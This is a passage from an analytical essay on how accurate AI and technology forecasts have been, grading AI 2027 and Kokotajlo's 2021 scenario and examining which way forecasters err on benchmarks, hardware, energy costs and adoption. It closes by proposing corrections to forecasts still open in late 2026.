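A scenario is not a set of median forecasts, though. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later, so progress somewhat slower than the scenario would not have surprised any of them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. When they started writing, its timeline was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

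In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with events. They expressed the result as a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. A simple version of the calculation is

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its pace was 2/6, or about 0.33, of the scenario's.

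| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the predicted curve | A pace of 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Higher than the authors' later estimates | Behind |
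| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace |

The SWE-bench prediction was a clear over-forecast. It required the best score to rise 13 points from 72%, but the score rose only 2.5 points. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, which is later than many readers assumed.

The time horizon result depends on which prediction the grader uses. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on the originally published curve, which contained an error, but slightly faster than in a typical model run that reaches superhuman coding in March 2027. Readers in 2025 saw the faulty curve, so grading only the corrected prediction would be generous to the forecasters.

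The prediction of how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies scored far below the others, mainly because the authors had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had predicted that the speed-up would grow from 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold, and later decided that it had grown from 1.0-fold to 1.2-fold. The increase would be as large as predicted, but measured from the original starting value, there would be no progress. One of the graders acknowledged this problem in a comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts and said they weren't sure how best to handle it.

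The largest training run was the possible exception among the computing-power forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, but they were very uncertain because companies reveal so little.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories, which reduces the weight of computing, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. A footnote says the authors preferred to average the categories because they were more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computation than about the amount itself. This choice is reasonable, but it accounts for a large part of the apparent delay.

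Dividing the scenario's timelines by the pace of progress so far gives later dates. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence 12 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become about 32 and the full 33 months become about 51, which moves the dates to December 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the dates are August 2027 and December 2028. This method assumes that progress stays behind by the same proportion, although the scenario has AI accelerating its own development.

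Later data made the scenario look more accurate. The authors raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. But the authors had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slow. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing those predictions.

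The largest error in August was on public attention. The authors had expected a survey to show AI rising in importance, but it showed no increase, much as the AI Digest respondents had over-forecast public concern. In the discussion below *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the authors suggested that this measure should perhaps not count towards the pace, since public attention does not make AI advance faster. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not.

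In November 2026, one important quantity, how much AI speeds up progress, moved ahead of the scenario. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the scenario reaches five months later. If the total speed-up was only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold, and the lead over the scenario could disappear.

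The authors had not expected this result. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more by November. They had already moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons had grown quickly. So the same small group over-forecast progress in the scenario and then, after correcting for that, probably under-forecast it.

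### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario by himself, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Predictions for | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
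|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of Kokotajlo's predictions were right, although the share that were wrong rose in the third year. One of the most impressive predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The grader thought that specific technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated AI's capabilities.

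The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It was also not fully independent, because the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who published AI 2027 with Kokotajlo two months later.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with almost two more years of evidence. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems. Propaganda grew less than he feared, and the internet did not divide as he expected. Nardo sees the same pattern in AI 2027, where the technical forecasts are roughly on track but China's AI companies still compete with one another.

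According to Nardo, forecasters did well on capabilities by extending trends on logarithmic graphs, while questions such as how voters will react to AI have no such graph. Kokotajlo gives a slightly different account in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, saying he predicted chatbots and agents mainly by asking what the obvious next step would be once the previous one worked. He did extend a trend in his political forecast. In 2021, he thought many technology companies were openly on the left and were using moderation to influence debate. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and their opponents to build separate systems in response. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others supported Donald Trump.

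The division between technical and social forecasts has exceptions, however. Kokotajlo under-forecast one social change, the spread of chatbots. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to them regularly by 2026, but by his account the number was already in the billions. He expected the conflict over US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, but it began in 2022. Some of his technical predictions were also wrong. For example, he expected developers to create agents by training language models on games, but they trained them on programming, mathematics and web research instead.

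Kokotajlo's forecast for chip factories was also too high. He expected enough new ones by 2024 to ease the chip shortage, but most were late and the shortage got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo agreed about the factories but rejected the general claim, because he had not predicted robots everywhere and had slightly underestimated the spread of AI. One missed forecast about factories does not settle their disagreement.

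The political forecasts are also harder to grade. Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run, but nobody has a reliable measure of how much AI propaganda changes opinions. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about its effects, but he also thinks it's possible that they are as large as he predicted and nobody has noticed.

People still discuss *What 2026 Looks Like* largely because so much of it came true. Other scenarios from 2021 may have made equally confident technical forecasts that failed, and few people would grade them now. This selection effect makes Kokotajlo's technical record look more typical of forecasters than it is. It explains less of the gap between his technical and political forecasts, since both come from the same essay. But if readers judged the essay mainly by its technical predictions, selection would explain part of that gap too.

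## Does the direction of error depend on the kind of quantity?

Kokotajlo forecast technology more accurately than politics, and the Metaculus forecasters under-forecast benchmarks and over-forecast computing. These results suggest that the direction of error depends partly on what people are forecasting. The nine cases below allow a broader test, but they also differ in who made the forecasts, when, and how far ahead.

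| Case | Forecasters | Years ahead | Direction | Size of error | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Chip engineers | 9–15 | Over | 2 to 14 times too high | 1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | One researcher (Biological Anchors) | About 5 | Under | 1.3-fold a year against 3-fold or more | 1 |
| Benchmark scores | Paid forecasters, experts, survey respondents | About 1 | Mostly under | From 7 points too high to 38 too low | 3 |
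| Dates of AI milestones | AI researchers | Up to 50 | Mixed until 2023, then under in mathematics | Up to 28 years too late | 2 |
| Simulating or explaining the brain | Project leaders and futurists | 9–25 | Over | Nothing achieved on time | 2 |
| Driverless cars and radiology | Executives and one researcher | 1–5 | Over | Several years too early | 2 |
| AI revenue | Survey respondents, superforecasters | About 1 | Under | A third to a half too low | 2 |
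| Safety-related quantities | Survey respondents, biology experts | Under 1 to over 5 | Both | Novices' success 5 times too high; virology test over 5 years too late | 3 |
| Mixed questions in two tournaments | Public forecasters, superforecasters, experts | ½–2 | Under on benchmarks; over on computing, papers and climate technology | Up to 60 times too high | 5 |

The last column is a rough judgement. Two results count as one observation if a single event, such as the release of an unusually strong model, could have pushed both errors in the same direction. Counted this way, well over 100 scored forecasts give about 20 observations. Some of those overlap because the tournaments and the benchmark contests covered some of the same years.

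### Many questions, one cause

Suppose the errors on n questions all have the same spread, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The average error is then only as reliable as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With 40 benchmark questions and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three. More questions hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

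Correlation between questions makes a lopsided result less surprising. If 40 questions were independent, outcomes would average at or above the 65th percentile for an unbiased forecaster about once in 2,000 tries. If the correlation between questions were 0.3, this would happen nearly one time in five.

Benchmark errors probably have a common cause. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. The correlation between errors must be well below 1, though, since the same respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Asking about the same few benchmarks in several years would reveal more about bias than asking about dozens in one year.

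### Hardware, benchmarks, science and deployment

The simplest grouping has four kinds of quantity, and each of them contains errors in both directions.

Forecasts erred in both directions within hardware, science and adoption. In hardware, chip engineers expected much higher clock speeds than chips reached, but Cotra and the XPT superforecasters expected a dollar to buy less computation than it did. In science, brain researchers promised a simulated brain too early, while AI researchers expected a famous open problem in mathematics to be solved decades later than it was. Driverless taxis and AI revenue both depend on how widely people use a technology, but forecasters overestimated driverless taxis and underestimated AI revenue.

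Benchmarks are the only kind of quantity for which forecast errors lean clearly in one direction. Most benchmark forecasts were too low, some by a very large margin, as on MATH in 2022. But the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 were too high, and several others were almost exact. There is therefore some reason to expect a benchmark forecast to be too low, but almost no reason to expect the same of a forecast about hardware, science or deployment.

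### Optimised targets, substitutes and obstacles

Quantities can be grouped more finely by how progress happens. The groups differ in whether developers are working directly to raise a measured number, whether many separate advances or only a few could raise it, and whether success requires an explanation, physical construction or someone's permission.

| Quantity | Measured and optimised | Many possible substitutes | Other requirements | Direction |
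|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | Yes | Yes | Few | Under |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Partly | Yes | Few | Under |
| AI revenue | Yes | Yes | Some construction | Under |
| SWE-bench Verified score | Yes | Yes | Few | Over |
| Computing per dollar | Yes | Yes | Construction | Both |
| Clock speed | Yes | No | Construction | Over |
| Driverless taxis | Partly | No | Construction and permission | Over |
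| Simulated brain | No | No | Explanation | Over |

Whether developers measure and optimise a quantity does not predict whether experts will over-forecast or under-forecast it. Chip makers measured clock speed precisely and worked hard to raise it, but it is among the largest over-forecasts in the table. Good measurement may matter more for how well forecasters judge their own uncertainty. Epoch AI reports that the AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time for benchmarks, but only 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. It suggests that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from for the latter two. Even so, respondents erred in opposite directions on them, forecasting too little revenue and too much public concern.

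The availability of substitutes predicts the direction of error better, and arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose a score will rise if any one of five independent ideas works, and each has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A forecaster who considers only one idea will say 30% and expect too little. Now suppose a driverless service needs five things, including reliable software, affordable vehicles and a permit, and each has an 80% chance of being ready in time. The chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A forecaster who considers only that each part is likely to be ready will expect too much.

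Experts mostly over-forecast the quantities in the table that depend on construction, explanation or permission. Computing per dollar is an exception, because it depends on new factories and Cotra still under-forecast it.

There are three reasons to distrust this finer grouping. First, three yes-or-no features can occur in eight combinations, so there are 256 possible rules for predicting "over" or "under" from them. With only eight quantities, some rule would fit most of the outcomes even if they were random. Second, the labels are debatable. Clock speed grew through both faster transistors and shorter steps, and an engineer in 1999 could reasonably have listed these as substitutes. Third, a feature that slows progress causes an over-forecast only if forecasters fail to allow for it. Forecasters knew in 2016 that driverless cars would need permits, for example, so they could have allowed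 for the delay.

Forecasts about other technologies provide a fairer test, since nobody devised the grouping to fit them.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds graded the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future* (Albright, 2002). Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that each judge used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and that a prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

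About 45% of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's main list passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which could mean something weaker than a 90% chance for each innovation. But Muehlhauser points out that they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83%. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely, so they were badly overconfident.

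Accuracy differed greatly by field. According to Albright, about 80% of the predictions in computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and defence. The judges gave their best grades to predictions of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and uses of lasers. They gave their worst to predictions of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

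This resembles the split between benchmarks and physical technology in the AI record, but it does not show that anyone under-forecast computers. A list of expected innovations can only reveal over-forecasts, because it omits whatever the forecasters failed to expect. Even the 80% in computing is lower than the confidence the forecasters expressed. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, addresses part of this problem by asking what someone would have predicted in 1966 by extending the pace of past change. That person would have expected far more than happened in new materials, transport, drugs and daily life, and too little only in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also accepts that technology forecasts are usually too optimistic, with computers and wireless telephones as exceptions.

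Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to long, steady trends in capability and cost. As a technology gets cheaper, more people can afford to experiment with it, and their improvements make it cheaper still. This resembles the idea of many substitutes, since a field with more contributors depends less on any one of them. However, steady trends can end. Clock speed had one of the steadiest trends in computing in 2001, and it levelled off within a few years.

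*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) gives less support to the grouping. It tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the data could not explain why, and this result does not show the direction of the remaining errors.

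The early-resolution effect may also distort the even split between early and late arrivals, because predictions of things that never arrived are probably left out of the comparison. The finding on robots seems at odds with the record of driverless cars, though Fye and colleagues used a wider range of forecasts than executives' public promises.

### Energy costs

Energy cost forecasts provide the most direct challenge to the finer grouping. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and the others came from statistical models based on either Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, or Wright's law, in which they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.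 In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had tested six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts.

Experts and models both under-forecast progress for five of the six technologies, with median forecasts above the actual cost. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. Wind energy is a clear example of under-forecasting. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that most experts surveyed in 2015 did not expect the fall in costs that followed. Over about five years, the cost of onshore wind fell by 35% to 46% with each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate.

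Wind farms need large structures, grid connections and planning permission, so forecasts for them should be too high if construction and permission determine the direction of error. The XPT forecasts of renewable hydrogen erred in the opposite direction, as experts expected less than half the actual cost. Forecasts of clean-energy costs have therefore erred in both directions, as have forecasts of hardware and benchmarks.

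*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, quotes two of the researchers warning against overinterpreting the result. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead, covered one period, and involved technologies whose costs tend to move together. Government support and growing markets helped several of them at once, so the six technologies may amount to only one or two independent observations.

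The idea of substitutes holds up better than the idea of physical obstacles, and the energy forecasts will test it. Manufacturers make modular technologies, such as solar panels, in large numbers of small identical units, so many firms can try many improvements quickly. Meng and colleagues also made forecasts for 2030, in which the models tend to predict lower costs than the experts do for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. If the models prove right, the experts will have underestimated progress in technologies with many chances to improve and overestimated it in those with few. Unlike the groupings of AI forecasts, this comparison was made before the outcomes were known.

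### The forecaster and the period

If the direction of error depends on who is forecasting, two groups should make opposite errors on the same question, and in a few cases they have. Outside forecasters expected too little revenue from AI companies, while OpenAI's projections for its latest quarter were too high. Car executives promised that driverless cars would arrive years earlier than the typical AI researcher expected. People selling a technology seem to give earlier dates than people who aren't.

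The difference between specialists and generalists is less consistent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses Steinhardt's benchmark contests to argue that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, however, reports that Hypermind's forecasters missed by the widest margins and that Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were better calibrated. Both can be right, because Steinhardt expected even less progress than Hypermind's forecasters in 2021, but he and other machine-learning researchers had improved by the following year and the forecasters had not.

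As in the tournaments, differences between forecasters cannot explain why the same group errs in both directions. AI Digest respondents, for example, underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

The period that the forecasts cover may explain part of the average error. Most measures of AI capability began to rise faster in about 2024. If that acceleration caused the under-forecasting, forecasts for earlier years should show no bias or overestimate progress. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. The tournament questions resolved by mid-2023 showed no overall bias. By contrast, Todd found widespread under-forecasting in the 18 months to October 2026.

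But the large under-forecasts on MATH and MMLU came in 2022 and 2023, before the acceleration. In 2025, when AI was improving unusually quickly, forecasters still overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, novices' performance in the laboratory, and the level of public concern. Faster progress can therefore raise the share of under-forecasts without determining which quantities are under-forecast.

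### Remembered forecasts and chosen questions

People remember bold failures, and that makes over-forecasting look more common than it is, especially for driverless cars and brain simulation.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and describes Steinhardt's 2021 contest as covering two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, when it covered four. Forecasters were nearly right on video recognition and too high on robustness to altered images, so omitting those two makes the mixed result look uniform.

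If selective memory caused all the apparent bias, scoring a complete set of questions would eliminate it. In the Metaculus tournament, the bias disappeared when all questions were pooled, but the differences between categories remained. Selective memory is therefore a good explanation for the reputation of driverless-car forecasts, but not for the difference in errors between benchmark and computing forecasts.

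Question writers tend to pick benchmarks on which models still do badly, because a test that models have nearly mastered is less interesting to ask about. On such benchmarks, forecasts can be too low by much more than they can be too high. The record score on MATH was 6.9% when forecasters predicted 12.7%. Since a record cannot fall, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be up to 87.3 points too low. Even forecasters with perfect medians would be too low on average on questions like this. On SWE-bench Verified, where the record started at 71.7%, a forecast of 88% could be 16.3 points too high but only 12 too low.

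This may help explain why the only benchmark clearly over-forecast in the survey was the one with the highest starting percentage. It does not explain everything, since the 2023 forecast for MMLU started from 67.5% and was still 14 points too low. It also cannot explain Prieto's result by itself, because room to rise does not bias outcome percentiles.

### How people extend a trend

Experiments on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period, suggest another possible cause. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told 227 people, nearly all Swiss university students, that a country had 974 cases of a disease and asked how many it would have after 30 days. They described the same growth to each participant in one of two ways, chosen at random.

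| Growth described as | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | About 1 million |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | About 1 million |
| 9% a day | 5,000 | About 13,000 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | About 13,000 |

Adding the first day's increase 30 times gives about 8,600 cases, so the median answer to the 26% version was much closer to a straight line than to the true curve. The answer of 256,000 corresponds to about eight doublings instead of ten. More than 80% of participants expected most others to answer too low, so knowing about the problem did not prevent it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced mathematical training make the same mistake.

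Graphs can help people estimate exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate day 30. On a logarithmic scale, estimates were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. The advantage over an ordinary graph largely disappeared for the fastest epidemics, unless the ordinary graph's vertical axis made the early growth look small.

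These results fit the under-forecasts of revenue and training costs. They fit specialists less well, because specialists usually see AI trends as doubling times on logarithmic graphs, the forms in which people judge exponential growth best. Chip engineers built exponential growth into their formulas and over-forecast clock speed. Kurzweil relied on exponential growth more than almost anyone, and most of his predictions for 2019 were wrong.

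Treating exponential growth as linear can also produce errors in both directions. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, offer a more general account. In one online experiment, which collected 793 sets of answers, people saw 50 past sales figures and predicted the next eight. The figures followed

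y = 50 + 300 × (x/50)ᵏ

plus some random noise, where x is time and k controls the shape. Sales speed up if k is above 1 and level off if it is below 1. Across their experiments, people guessed too low when growth was steep, which psychologists call damping, and too high when it was shallow or levelling off. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have learned what growth usually looks like and adjust unusual trends towards it.

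On this account, the growth rate matters more than the kind of quantity. Forecasters underestimated revenue and training budgets, which were growing very fast, and overestimated carbon capture and public concern about AI, which were hardly growing. Wind and solar equipment is as physical as carbon capture, but its costs were falling quickly, and experts underestimated the fall.

The experiments measure forecasts against a trend that continues, however, and real trends can break. It helps to split an error into two parts:

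forecast − outcome = (forecast − trend) + (trend − outcome)

The first part shows whether people adjusted the past trend up or down, and the second shows whether the trend lasted. Three earlier forecasts have enough data for this calculation.

| Quantity | Forecast | Trend extended | Outcome | Forecast − trend | Trend − outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed in 2010, GHz | 11.5 | 45 | 5.2 | −33.5 | +39.8 |
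| MMLU score in June 2023, % | 72.5 | 85 | 86.4 | −12.5 | −1.4 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026, $ billion | 90 | 141 | 131 by November | −51 | +10 |

In all three cases, the forecasters expected progress to slow from the earlier trend: 41% yearly growth in clock speed in the 1990s, the previous year's MMLU gain in log-odds, and 4.7-fold growth in revenue during 2025. The chip engineers' forecast was too high only because clock speed almost stopped rising.

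Expecting a slowdown is sensible on average. Harvey and Reimers cite a competition with 3,003 real data series in which damping the trend improved statistical forecasts over longer horizons. But forecasters can also damp growth unintentionally through their choice of statistical method. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard ways of fitting an S-shaped curve to early data tend to put its final level too low, sometimes even after 30% of the growth has happened. This could lead to under-forecasts of adoption or revenue, whose final levels are unknown, but not of scores on a benchmark with a known maximum of 100%.

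The kind of quantity may therefore matter mainly because it affects how long growth lasts. If developers can switch to another method when one stops working, the trend is more likely to continue, and forecasts that assume a slowdown will be too low. If growth depends on one mechanism, it can stop so suddenly that even a cautious forecast is too high. Trends can also speed up. The energy models extended past trends without any human caution and still underestimated how far costs would fall, so costs must have begun to fall faster. Progress on MATH also sped up in 2022, when even a forecast well above the past trend was too low.

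Three examples cannot establish this account, and it covers only quantities with a past trend to extend. Markram had no series of increasingly complete brain simulations to extrapolate from, and the car executives had prototypes and plans but no record of growing driverless fleets. Their forecasts were much too early. AI researchers also had no record of machines solving famous open problems in mathematics, but their forecasts were decades too late.

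## Reading today's AI forecasts in light of past errors

Past errors can help readers judge forecasts still open in December 2026, but only if the old and new forecasts are similar enough. The table lists eight open forecasts and any correction that past errors support. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027.

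| Forecaster | Quantity or event | Forecast | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | An AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | Earlier, by two years or more |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance by 2100; 2050 if it happens | Perhaps earlier, by an unknown amount |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI matters at least as much as electricity by 2040 | 70% chance | None |
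| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | A wider range |
| Economists, winter 2025–26 | US GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% a year | None |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | A wider range |
| Dario Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability reliably diagnoses problems in very advanced AI | 2030–2035 | Too few comparable cases |
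| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | 50% chance by 2030 | Too few comparable cases |

### LEAP's dates for AGI and eight-hour tasks

The strongest case for a correction is the forecast for eight-hour tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an AI to reach 80% success on them by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, the slow long-run rate, it would reach eight hours by autumn 2027. Starting from the 3.1 hours that METR reported before the survey closed, it would reach eight hours by February 2027 at the same rate. The experts expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, so for their 2030 forecast to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to between two and a half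 and three years.

The AGI forecast is harder to correct. LEAP asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they will agree if they do. To count as AGI, an AI must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

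The median expert gave this an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall 50% date is therefore in the late 2050s, and anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' median has already moved their forecast several years earlier by mistake. (The calculation is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers.)

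LEAP also asked how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Nobody can grade these answers precisely, and forecasters have not clearly underestimated AI's wider effects so far.

Revisions to the forecasts offer a partial check on them before 2040. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, their revisions should average about zero, because they can't know in advance which way new evidence will point. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts who took both surveys raised their average level from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. One increase may only reflect surprising news, but several in a row would suggest the panel reacts too slowly.

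### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, the whole group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

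The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Forecasters have overreacted to single striking results before, as some did on FrontierMath after o3. Lifland and colleagues also made simple extrapolations of research skill, staff productivity and task automation, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But these all assume that recent trends will continue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

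In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures forecasts have erred in both directions since April 2025, which is a stronger reason to widen the range of dates than to move the central date.

### A worked correction for time horizons

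In November 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours. If it doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

h(t) = 27 × 2^(t/T)

After a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 270 hours and one of 7 months gives about 90. If a forecaster who has been using 7 months adds the 180-hour difference to correct for the faster growth, the correction works only for this starting point and this date. After two years, the two rates give about 2,700 and 290 hours, a difference of about 2,450.

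On a logarithmic scale, the gap between forecasts at the faster and slower rates grows by 1.6 doublings a year, so the same yearly correction works for any date and any starting horizon. An error in the starting level doesn't grow on this scale. If the true horizon today is half the measured one, every later forecast is too high by a factor of two.

The faster rate may be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gives earlier doubling times that show how much the rate has changed.

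| Period | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Increase | 27 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 1.74 | – | 90 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.97 | 0.23 | 106 hours |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 2.70 | 0.73 | 176 hours |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.33 | 0.63 | 272 hours |

A forecaster who assumed each time that the latest rate would last would have forecast too low a rate three times, by an average of 0.53 doublings a year. If this bias continues, the forecast should rise to 3.86 doublings, or about 390 hours. If the rate is now as likely to fall as to rise, the central forecast should stay at about 270 hours, but a typical past error of 0.57 doublings would still put a range of about 180 to 400 hours around it. The data can't settle which assumption is right, because there are only three changes and the long-run average overlaps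 with 2024.

A corrected horizon does not translate directly into a date for automation. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding earlier, partly because he and his colleagues had shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and partly because he had cut the 80% horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that cut alone makes the date about six months earlier.

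### Forecasts that combine capability, deployment and institutions

Karger and colleagues point out that forecasts of AI's economic effects are forecasts of both what AI can do and how widely people will use it. LEAP's AGI date depends on even more factors. A capable enough AI could be too expensive, or its developer could withhold it from sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The panel also has to agree that the AI qualifies.

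Here is an invented forecast made at the end of 2026, with the number of years each stage takes.

| Assumption | Capability | Affordable product on sale | Panel agrees | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
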